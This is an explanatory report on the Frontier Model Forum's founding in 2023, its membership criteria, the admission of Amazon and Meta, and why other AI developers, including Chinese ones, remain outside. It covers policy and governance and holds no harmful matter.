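# The Frontier Model Forum: Founding, Membership and Governance

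## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and why did four competitors found it?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation through which large AI companies work together on the safety and security of their most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and according to the Forum's *Membership* page, these six are its current members. The Forum publishes accounts of good safety practice, supports research, and helps its members share information about threats to their models. Its home page, *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, describes its concern as "significant risks to public safety and national security". The examples given there are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

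A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In mid-2023, examples included OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Much of the Frontier Model Forum's published work since then concerns safety frameworks, in which a company sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds any. The Forum's *Publications* list includes a November 2024 brief on the components of these frameworks, a February 2025 brief on risk thresholds, and a series of technical reports that began in April 2025.

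### The White House commitments

In the summer of 2023, American politicians wanted something done about AI but had no law they could use. Zakrzewski and Tiku reported in the Washington Post article *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up* that Congress was in the early stages of drafting legislation, the Federal Trade Commission had only begun to look into OpenAI, and the European Union's legislation was years from taking effect. ChatGPT had made the risks of scams, lost jobs and political manipulation easy to imagine. Politicians therefore pressed the companies to take voluntary steps.

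On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to a set of commitments on AI. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight commitments. Among other things, the companies promised to let insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to guard unreleased models against theft, to develop ways of marking AI-generated images and sound, and to publish reports on what new models can and cannot do.

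In the second commitment, the one that matters for the Forum, the companies agreed to work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they could "develop, advance, and adopt" shared standards for frontier safety. Such a forum might set up technical working groups, and the companies would work closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate".

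The commitments were voluntary and had no legal force. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out at the time that they covered only future models more powerful than those already on the market. Fortune (2023) noted that some of them called for outside oversight without detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House presented the commitments as a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

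### The announcement of 26 July

Five days later four of the seven companies announced the Forum in a joint statement, which appears both in Google's *Frontier Model Forum* and in a press release from Anthropic (2023). They gave it four aims:

1. Advance AI safety research, in order to reduce the risks of frontier models and make independent, standardised evaluations possible.
2. Identify best practices for developing and deploying these models, and help the public understand the technology.
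3. Work with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies to share knowledge about trust and safety risks.
4. Support applications of AI to large social problems such as climate change, the early detection of cancer, and cyber threats.

The founders credited the US government, among others, with important contributions to AI safety, but did not mention the White House commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, published the following week, called the Forum the realisation of the four companies' promise. The Forum's fourth aim gives the same three examples as the White House's eighth commitment, in the same order. Its second aim, on public understanding, also shares the phrase "the nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact of the technology" with that commitment, so whoever drafted the announcement had the White House text at hand or had helped to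 write it.

At the White House, the companies had promised a forum through which they would *adopt* shared standards. In the announcement, they spoke of identifying and promoting best practices and supporting standards, but mentioned no duty for members to follow any. They have since revised the four aims.

The founders' priorities for the first year were best practices, research, and secure channels for sharing information between companies and governments. The research agenda included adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave), mechanistic interpretability (working out from a model's internals how it produces its outputs) and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check). The first planned product was a public library of tests and benchmarks for frontier models.

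The Forum hardly existed as an institution yet. The founders said they would establish a charter, governance and funding, with a working group and an executive board to lead the effort. They promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide strategy, with members "representing a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". They planned to consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design within weeks. Membership would be open to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety and were willing to contribute.

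Some of these promises were not fulfilled right away. In its December 2023 *Year in Review*, the Frontier Model Forum again promised to announce the advisory board, this time in 2024. In May 2024, its *Our purpose* page still used the future tense for the charter, the funding and both boards. The page may simply have been out of date, since by then the Forum had an executive director and was admitting new members.

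### A definition that no model met

In the announcement, the founders defined a frontier model as a large machine-learning system that can handle many kinds of task and whose abilities "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every existing model, because none can exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. On that reading, GPT-4 was not a frontier model in July 2023, and no founder qualified for membership, because the first condition was to develop and deploy frontier models.

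The oddity probably comes from the White House text, which limits its commitments to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The limit makes sense in a promise about future releases, because a company can compare its next model with those already on sale to see whether the promise applies. It makes much less sense as a test for membership. Even if each model were compared with those available just before its release, it would lose its frontier status as soon as it became an existing model. The founders evidently used the term more loosely, to mean companies working at the leading edge.

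The emphasis on future models also suited the founders' politics. Zakrzewski and Tiku connected it with remarks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on a world tour that May and June. Altman said that OpenAI was not asking for regulation of current models, open-source models or small companies, and that rules should wait for vastly more powerful models.

Later usage has dropped the paradox. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) defines the term as a general-purpose system "matching or exceeding" the most capable models in use, and calls it a moving label. Legislators have tried to give it a stable definition based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations in EU law and 10<sup>26</sup> in California and New York.

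### The founders' reasons

Each company supplied a statement for the launch. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that companies creating AI have a responsibility to ensure that it "is safe, secure, and remains under human control", and that the Forum would bring the technology sector together to do so. Kent Walker of Google stressed the pooling of technical expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected the Forum to play a vital role in coordinating best practices and sharing safety research. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that AI would need oversight and governance for society to benefit from it. Makanju called it vital for companies, especially those with the most powerful models, to "align on common ground", and said the Forum was in a position to act quickly.

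These statements explain why the companies wanted to cooperate on safety better than they explain why four competitors needed a new organisation for it. The White House commitment allowed them to join an existing body, and the Partnership on AI was available. Google and Microsoft were founding members of this non-profit, which dates from 2016 and works on the responsible use of AI. In the announcement, the companies praised the Partnership but gave no reason for not using it. Makanju came closest to giving one. A body made up only of the companies with the most powerful models can discuss problems that other organisations do not have, and it needs agreement from fewer parties.

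The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit outside the Forum, argued that companies racing to build advanced AI have an incentive to cut corners on safety, because being careful takes time that a rival may not spend. It saw the Forum as an opportunity for companies to counter that incentive by sharing information and consulting outside experts to reduce risks that affect everyone. The argument is sound but incomplete, because common standards relieve the pressure of a race only if each company can trust the others to follow them, and the Forum's announcement included no way to check.

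The companies were also proposing to write safety standards while legislators were still deciding whether to write any. According to Zakrzewski and Tiku, consumer advocates had long complained that such industry bodies distract policymakers and derail legislation. Social media companies had earlier set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism to share information about terrorist threats on their services, and Meta had created and funded an Oversight Board to review its content decisions. The day before the launch, Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that the companies now building and financing AI were the ones that had escaped regulation over social media, and he named Google, Meta and Microsoft. These circumstances explain why many people were suspicious of the announcement, but they don't prove that the founders wanted to forestall a law, and the founders' own statements called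 for oversight.

### Reception

Writing in Fortune, Confino (2023) called the Forum possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who wrote a book on lobbying, told Confino that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist, and that a company's representatives are there for its shareholders. He still expected lawmakers to use the Forum, though cautiously, because the companies know how their systems work and regulators will always be behind. Fagan considered policymakers, not the organisation seeking influence, responsible for preventing undue influence.

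In *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, an article on the technology news site Futurism, Dupré judged the Forum "mostly symbolic", though a start, because no government could enforce its rules with fines or prosecutions. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, doubted that the members would get as far as having rules. In ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals*, Litan put the chance at "practically zero" that such determined competitors would find a common solution and see it implemented everywhere, in both open and closed models. A practice that only the largest developers followed would fail that test but could still be worth having, and Litan did think it good that the companies would at least look for solutions.

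The fullest academic criticism came a week after the launch from Rumman Chowdhury, a responsible AI fellow at Harvard and chief executive of Humane Intelligence. In Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023), Chowdhury compared the arrangement to asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change. Company leaders often argue that regulating the technology well takes experience of building it. Chowdhury thought it odd to conclude that the builders best understand the harms, because people who are not trying to maximise profit have a different perspective. Chowdhury said such a body should be independent, include governments, civil society and businesses that build on the models, and not depend on the goodwill of chief executives. Chowdhury thought another purely advisory body would add little, and recommended copying three features of Meta's Oversight Board: a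 trust controls its money, its decisions are enforceable, and it pays its members properly. Chowdhury allowed that any attempt at collaboration was a step in the right direction, and hoped the Forum would quickly open to civil society and governments.

Kate Devlin, a senior lecturer in social and cultural AI at King's College London, was more supportive, telling ITPro that the Forum was welcome "in principle" and that the plan to involve wider partners was a good step. But Devlin had reservations, saying that the announcement focused on technical methods when responsible development also has a social side, and that the people who examine the technology's effects should have no conflict of interest.

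The warmest welcome came from people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. In the thread *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with that community, a commenter called SammyDMartin wrote that the plan seemed very good at first glance and much better once one noticed that Meta was not on the list. Meta had just released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download, and the commenter took its absence as evidence that membership demanded something Meta did not want to give up, though this was a guess about motives. Had Meta joined without changing its approach, the commenter wrote, one might suspect that "the whole thing was for show". OpenAI's spokeswoman, Kayla Wood, said the list of members was short because this was "an initial launch", and that other companies were welcome.

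### What kind of body it is

Journalists disagreed about what the four companies had created. Bloomberg's *AI Leaders Create Industry Watchdog as Government Scrutiny Grows* (2023) called it a "watchdog", Marketplace described it as the companies' own regulatory body, and Confino called it a trade organisation. Fung's CNN report, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announce industry group to promote safe AI* (2023), described it as an industry body that would work on ways to regulate advanced AI.

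Confino's term, "trade association", fits best. A trade association is an organisation that companies in one industry set up, pay for and govern to pursue shared interests. It may do valuable technical work, and safety is a real shared interest, since an accident at one company can damage them all. But its authority comes from its members, who join by choice and can leave. A regulator's authority comes from law, so it can demand information from a company, forbid a product or impose a fine without the company's consent.

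Some bodies combine self-regulation with federal oversight, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. By 2026, the leaders of the Forum's founding companies were arguing in public over what kind of institution AI needed. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block the release of an AI model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, like FINRA. Altman proposed a US-led international forum.

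That September the news site The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the body would set standards for how companies test models before release and report safety incidents, and for how outside auditors earn certification. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody had yet spelled out how the authority would enforce its standards. Even so, three of the Forum's four founders were evidently looking outside the Forum for something closer to a regulator.

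Multi-stakeholder bodies and trade associations differ in who belongs to them. The Partnership on AI (2023) describes itself as a community of academic, civil society, industry and media organisations. In October 2023 it published guidance on releasing large AI models safely, which experts from Meta, Microsoft and other companies had written with academics and civil society groups, and asked the public for comments. The Forum also consults outsiders and has joined multi-stakeholder projects, but only AI developers can become members.

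### Timeline

- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Forum.
- 25 October 2023: The Forum names Chris Meserole, previously of the Brookings Institution, as its first executive director. DailyAI's *Big Tech AI companies launch $10 million AI Safety Fund* (2023) reports the new research fund on the same day.
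- 8 February 2024: The Forum becomes a founding member of a consortium that a US government agency has convened to develop ways of measuring AI safety, as it explains in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*.
- 1 April 2024: The AI Safety Fund begins its first round of grants.
- 20 May 2024: Amazon and Meta join. In its notice the Frontier Model Forum calls itself the only industry-supported body dedicated to the safety of frontier models.
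- 28 March 2025: The Forum announces an information-sharing agreement, which it describes as the first of its kind.
- 22 April 2025: The Forum begins its series of technical reports on safety frameworks.
- 6 April 2026: Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies are using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models by harvesting their outputs.
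- 4 June 2026: The Forum gives testimony on AI security to a subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee.
- 24 September 2026: The Information reports the plan for a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI.
- 10 November 2026: Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Forum has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards. It resembles the scoring system that security specialists use for software flaws.

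## Who can join, and how did Amazon and Meta get in?

Companies can join the Forum if they can develop or run AI models near the frontier, have a record of work on safety, and agree to take part and pay. The founders included a first version of these conditions in their joint announcement of July 2023, which Google published. The Forum later put a more detailed list on its *Membership* page. The table compares the announcement with the page as it read in June 2025.

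| | July 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Develop and deploy frontier models | Prove the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale |
| Safety | Show a strong commitment to safety, through technical and institutional approaches | Acknowledge the risks publicly and publish guidelines for handling them; prove that safety reviews can delay or suspend a deployment; prove support for safety research, including outside evaluations |
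| Contribution | Be willing to join in common projects and support the Forum's work | Commit to taking part in workshops and activities, and to at least three years of funding |

The founders invited "organizations", while the later criteria apply to "member firms". In 2023, an applicant could meet most of the conditions by stating its intentions. The later criteria require applicants to give the Forum evidence of their capability, safety reviews and support for research, and to publish some of their safety policy.

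### Developing or deploying

In 2023 a member had to develop *and* deploy frontier models. Under the later criterion, an applicant only has to show that it is able to do one or the other. A company with enough money, computing power and researchers could therefore argue that it qualifies before it has released a frontier model. So could a cloud company that runs other developers' models for many customers. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models alongside its own.

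The *Membership* page is not entirely consistent. It introduces the criteria by referring to members' ability to "develop and deploy" frontier systems at scale, but the criteria themselves require only one or the other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, published in December 2025, also uses "develop or deploy", so this is probably the requirement that applies.

### The twelve-month definition

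The capability criterion depends on what the Forum means by a frontier model. The founders' definition, read literally, covered no existing model. By September 2024, the Forum's *Our mission* page had a different definition, which applies only to membership. There, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model "widely deployed for at least 12 months", as measured by "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". The Forum still used this definition in September 2026.

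The applicant's model has to beat the best model that was already in wide use twelve months before the application.

A developer applying on 5 December 2026 would have to beat the models that were in wide use by 5 December 2025, but not later ones. Those models include Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, all released in November 2025. If the developer applied a week later, it would also have to beat GPT-5.2, which OpenAI launched on 11 December 2025.

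Frontier models can improve a lot in a year. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a congressional subcommittee, includes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. Scores were roughly 60% at the start of 2025, and the leading models at the start of 2026 reached about 80%. On this test, a company that applied in early 2026 with a model scoring 65% would have cleared the year-old bar while trailing the leaders by 15 percentage points. Anthropic has since reported 93% for its Mythos model, but an applicant in December 2026 would not have to match that, because the bar is still set by the models of late 2025 and is probably close to 80%.

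The definition calls for a range of benchmarks, so one coding test would not settle an application. The Forum has not published which benchmarks it uses, or whether a new model must beat older ones on all of them or only on average. This could affect who qualifies, because a new model might beat two older models on average but still lose to one in mathematics and to the other in programming.

The alternative route is through "high-risk capability assessments", which test for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. A model with middling general scores but unusual skill at hacking could qualify this way. That seems sensible for an organisation concerned with severe risks, because the developer of such a model would have the same safety problems as the market leaders.

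Under the definition, a model raises the standard that other developers must meet only after it has been "widely deployed" for twelve months. A model that its developer keeps in-house, or offers only to a few selected customers, therefore never raises it. As a result, the standard follows what the public can use, which may be well behind what the leading companies have built.

According to the *Our mission* page, the Forum deliberately made the definition wider than the current state of the art to include more of those who could contribute to its work. The wider definition is also practical, because only one or two companies have the best model at any given moment, and a stricter test would disqualify most of the Forum's own members every time a rival took the lead. A developer can be behind all six members and still pass, so capability alone does not explain why the Forum is so small.

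### A record of safety

The safety criterion has three parts, and outsiders can check only the one on documentation with any confidence. That part requires a member to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose both public safety and societal risks, and to disclose its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating them. Anyone can check whether the statement and guidelines exist, but it is harder to judge whether the guidelines are good enough, because the criterion sets no minimum content. A safety framework would clearly qualify, but a few pages of general principles could also count as "guidelines".

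Members must also have processes for assessing a model's safety throughout its life, and must prove that these "may lead to the delay or suspension" of its deployment. On paper this is the most demanding criterion, because it concerns whether safety reviewers can delay a product that the rest of the company wants to sell. However, applicants give their evidence to the Forum and do not have to publish it. Because of the word "may", a review process that has never delayed a release would meet the condition as long as it could, in principle, do so. The criterion does not require a company to show any actual decisions, which would be needed to tell whether its models have all been safe enough or its reviewers always give way.

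The last part is support for AI safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. The Forum does not say how much support is enough or what form it should take. The criterion seems to allow either paying for a university project or letting an outside laboratory test an unreleased model. Only the second lets outsiders assess the company's own safety, and it may produce findings the company does not like.

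### Taking part, paying, and who decides

The founders had asked only for a willingness to contribute, but a member must now commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and other activities and to helping fund its safety work for at least three years. Contribution is the easiest criterion to measure, because the Forum can see who attends and who has paid its dues. The three-year minimum makes it more expensive for a company to join just for the announcement and then leave.

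The rest requires judgement about what counts as deployment "at scale", which benchmarks to use, whether a set of guidelines is adequate, and whether a review process has real power. The *Membership* page gives an email address for enquiries but does not explain who assesses applications. Each member firm appoints one of the directors, so the existing members presumably have the final say and would be judging a competitor's safety record. They may well be the best qualified to do it, but the Forum does not publish applications, assessments or refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the members have applied the same standard to every applicant.

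### The entry of Amazon and Meta

The Frontier Model Forum dates the entry of Amazon and Meta to 20 May 2024, ten months after its launch. It wrote in its announcement that both companies, like all member firms, had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying frontier AI models" and had a record of building safety measures into their development process. "Building toward" is even looser than "develop", since a company can build toward a frontier model for years without producing one.

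The announcement did not explain how the two companies had met these conditions, and it did not name any model, safety policy or review process at either firm. Most of it described what the companies would do next, such as helping to develop best practices and sharing lessons with the other members. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, welcomed them and looked forward to working with each on "the science and practice of AI safety".

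The companies' own statements were equally general. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said Meta had long been committed to a "safer and open AI ecosystem" and wanted to share best practices that would help keep its products and models safe. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, said the company would work with its partners on science, standards and best practices while putting in place safeguards to protect consumers. Neither mentioned weapons, cyber attacks or any other severe risk, although these are the Forum's main concern.

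The Forum reported that it established new membership criteria and an application process between July 2023 and June 2024. This appears in its first Form 990, the public return that US non-profits file each year with the tax authority, using data from Siviq, a website that republishes such returns. Amazon and Meta were the only companies to join in that period, so they were probably the first to go through the process. The return gives no date for the criteria, so it is unclear whether the Forum wrote them before the two companies applied or while it was already talking to them.

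It is also unclear whether the criteria were public when Amazon and Meta joined. In the return, which Meserole signed in February 2025, the Forum said it had "recently" added information about eligibility to its website. The detailed list of June 2025 may therefore be the one Amazon and Meta had to satisfy, or a later revision of it.

### What the two companies had published

Amazon and Meta had both made public promises about safety before they joined. They signed the White House commitments in July 2023. That October, before a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, each published an account of its safety policies at the British government's request. Meta had also issued a guide to responsible use with Llama 2, for developers who wanted to build on the model.

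Neither Amazon nor Meta had published a safety framework for severe risks when it joined the Forum. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, lists Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* under a Meta web address dated February 2025, nine months after Meta joined. Amazon published its framework in the same month.

Membership was probably not the main reason for these documents. On 21 May 2024, the day after Amazon and Meta joined the Forum, *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes* (Besley, 2024) listed both among the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories of these commitments, which came out of a summit in Seoul, promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Amazon and Meta published theirs on that schedule. Microsoft, a founding member of the Forum, did not publish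 its own until then either.

Amazon and Meta had general safety policies but no full safety framework when they joined, and the same was true of Microsoft. The Forum must therefore have accepted general policies as meeting its requirement for "guidelines", unless it gave Amazon and Meta credit for promises they were about to make in Seoul or for documents they had shown it in private.

### Why Meta's entry mattered

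In May 2024 Meta was the leading American publisher of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It had released Llama 3 as one a month earlier. The Forum's founders mostly kept their strongest models on their own servers and sold access to them.

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, close a customer's account, repair a safeguard that has failed, or withdraw the model. Once the parameters are public, it can do none of this for the copies that other people hold, and those people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Safety then depends almost entirely on testing before release. The Forum's criterion on review processes is hard to apply to such a company, which can delay a deployment but has no real means of suspending one. Meserole described a related danger to Congress in 2026, saying that malicious users no longer have to worry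 about safeguards when models that rivals trained on the outputs of stronger American ones are openly released.

Meta's entry therefore meant that guidance for all members had to make sense for open-weight releases as well, or allow exceptions. In return, the Forum gained the developer whose models were the hardest to control after release, which made its choices before release matter the most. A group of companies that all sold access to closed models could have agreed on good practice more easily, but their agreement would have left out open-weight releases, which were a large part of the problem.

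Meta's entry in May 2024 also tested an online commenter's guess, made at the launch, that membership required giving up something Meta wanted to keep. Meta went on publishing the parameters of its models after it joined, beginning with Llama 3.1 that July, so membership clearly did not require it to abandon open release, the practice that set it apart. If the commenter meant open release, the guess was wrong or the requirement had been dropped by the time Meta joined. The commenter also suspected that without such a requirement the Forum would be only for show. Meta's releases do not confirm this, since a company can improve its testing without giving up open release.

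In December 2023, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance to promote open development of AI. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon were all missing, and suggested that the first four might have stayed away because they already had the Forum. That could not explain Amazon's absence, because Amazon belonged to neither group at the time. Five months later Meta was a member of both, so it evidently considered them compatible.

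### The members in 2026

The Forum has announced no new members since Amazon and Meta joined, and no departures. The latest dated list, in Meserole's testimony of 4 June 2026, has six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole added that all six were party to the Forum's voluntary agreement on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* set out its rating system for jailbreaks. It included statements from officials at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI but none from Meta, which might raise some doubt about Meta's membership. Sarah Heck of Anthropic thanked the security experts "across member companies" who had put the framework together, but did not name the companies.

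The missing quotation is weak evidence about Meta's membership, since Meta may have had no part in this project or its statement may not have been ready in time. There is more direct evidence that Meta belongs to the Forum. Meserole's list includes it, and the Frontier Model Forum's December 2025 annual report names Polina Zvyagina, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, as one of six board members. If the three-year funding commitment applied to Meta from the day it joined, the commitment runs until May 2027. Meta was a member in June 2026, and there is no sign that it has left since.

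### Suspension and expulsion

The Forum has published conditions for joining, but no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. The *Membership* page, the *Our mission* page and the annual report do not mention one, or state whether members must keep meeting the criteria after joining. This could matter in practice because of the twelve-month definition. If a company stopped improving its models, they would no longer meet the definition about a year after competitors' better models came into wide use. It is not clear whether the company would then lose its membership, keep it, or qualify in another way, such as by deploying another developer's models.

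Rules of this kind normally belong in an organisation's bylaws, so the Forum may have them but not have published them. Form 990 requires non-profits to explain whether and how the public can see their governing documents. In the return that Siviq reproduces, the Forum said it had spent its first year developing these documents and had added information on eligibility and governance to its website. It promised to do more the following year, but did not say that the public could obtain the bylaws.

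## Why are smaller, open-weight and Chinese developers outside?

The Forum has six members and has not publicly explained why other developers are not members. For each one, either a rule bars the company, it fails one of the criteria, it has never applied, or the members turned it down.

No published rule bars open-weight or foreign developers. The criteria on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page do not mention countries or how models are released, and Meta has stayed a member while publishing the weights of its models. The Forum's unpublished bylaws could contain a restriction, but nothing in its public documents suggests one.

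Support for open-weight models does not separate members from non-members either. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. Anthropic had not signed. At least four of the Forum's six members therefore signed the same letter as Nvidia, which is not a member.

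The Forum does not publish applications or refusals, and no application from any of the developers discussed below is on public record. If a company asked informally and was discouraged, there would be no public record of it. Outsiders can only compare the Forum's membership criteria with what each company has published.

### Seven developers and the criteria

The table covers seven developers outside the Forum. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now called SpaceXAI), makes the Grok models. Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips and also releases its own models. Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai) are Chinese.

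The grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's panel of seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The nine did not include Nvidia, Cohere, or the Forum members Amazon and Microsoft. The risk assessment grade covers both a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders, so it is only a rough guide to outside testing.

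The last column shows who signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul in May 2024. All six current members of the Forum signed them.

| Developer | Within a year of the frontier? | Published safety framework | Outside testing, and grade for risk assessment | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Probably | Yes, last updated December 2025 | Reports independent tests of hacking ability; D- | Signed |
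| Nvidia | Has the resources, but its own models are harder to place | Yes, 2025 | No grade | Signed later |
| Mistral | Unclear | No | Little to assess; F | Signed |
| Cohere | Doubtful | Yes, 2025 | No grade | Signed |
| DeepSeek | Probably | No | Little to assess; F | Did not sign |
| Alibaba | Probably | No | Little to assess; F | Did not sign |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Probably | No | Little to assess; F | Signed |

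A company that got an F from the Future of Life Institute could still pass the Forum's test. The Institute relied mostly on public information, and xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not return its questionnaire. An applicant can show the Forum most of its evidence in private, but its safety guidelines have to be public.

xAI comes closest to meeting the criteria on paper. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets two numerical conditions for deploying a model. It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI wrote with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI also reports that independent testers found its models worse than a human professional at realistic hacking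 tasks. Among the standards it consults, it lists "industry best practices from the Frontier Model Forum", with red-teaming protocols as the example.

One reviewer on the institute's panel saw "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research. The panel also found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, and nobody with clear authority to make that decision. Those two gaps bear directly on the Forum's requirement for safety reviews that can delay or suspend a deployment. xAI could answer that its framework describes its two thresholds as conditions for deployment. The existing members would have to decide whether that was enough.

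Meta, the lowest-graded Forum member in the Index, received a D+ for risk assessment, not far above xAI's D-. Since Meta is a member, the Forum could probably have found a way to admit xAI too, so the membership criteria alone don't easily explain xAI's absence. Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI may have made both sides reluctant, but neither xAI nor the Forum has given a reason.

Nvidia could also make a good case for membership. It has published a framework and probably has the expertise and resources the capability criterion requires. In March 2026, according to the news site DevStyler, Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and six other companies to build "open, frontier-level foundation models" on Nvidia's computers. This is stronger evidence of ambition and money than of a finished frontier model, but the Forum treated "building toward" such a model as enough in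 its announcement about Amazon and Meta.

Capability is the more likely reason for Cohere's absence. It has a published framework, but it focuses on models for business customers and does not usually compete for the highest scores on general benchmarks. Of the seven, it is the most likely to be outside simply because it is smaller.

Mistral may never have wanted to join the Forum. It had the lowest overall score of the nine companies in the Index, and the panel found that its leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and at times dismiss them. Forum members must publicly acknowledge those risks. Mistral did so in general terms when it signed the Seoul commitments, but joining would mean repeating in its own name something its leaders seem not to believe.

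### Does capability keep Chinese developers out?

Their models' limited capability probably kept Chinese developers out in the past, but the best of them should now pass the Forum's capability test. Under its twelve-month definition, their models must be less than a year behind.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee hearing on 4 June that leading foreign models used to take 12 to 18 months to match American ones, and that the gap had fallen to about four to six months (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Jack Cable, the head of the software security company Corridor, told the same hearing that open-weight models were only "a couple months behind".

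Suppose a Chinese developer applied in June 2026 with a model five months behind the leaders, equal to the best American models of January 2026. To qualify, it would have to beat models that were in wide use in June 2025, so it would pass with about seven months to spare. A model 15 months behind would match the American models of March 2025 and fail.

These are estimates for the leading foreign models as a group, and Meserole did not say which companies or tests they were based on. A developer could be five months behind in programming and much further behind in something else. Still, the average would have to be badly wrong for every Chinese developer to fall short on capability, so that is unlikely to be the reason if the members consider DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu ineligible.

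A better explanation is that none of the three had published a safety framework by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute recommended that each do so. Its panel thought their grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices. One reviewer described leaving the safety of highly advanced systems to government guidance as "complete passivity". A company that only follows the law may be safe enough in practice, but it has little evidence of its own safety work to show the Forum.

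### Zhipu as a test case

Of the three Chinese developers, Zhipu should find the criteria easiest to meet. It was the only one to sign the Seoul commitments, alongside the Forum's members, so it was evidently willing to make safety promises in a Western-led process. It was also the only non-member to answer the institute's questionnaire. The panel considered Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products and having some arrangements for responding to incidents.

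But signing meant promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Zhipu still had not published one in June 2026, so it does not meet the Forum's criteria on a strict reading. The panel gave it little credit for the signature alone.

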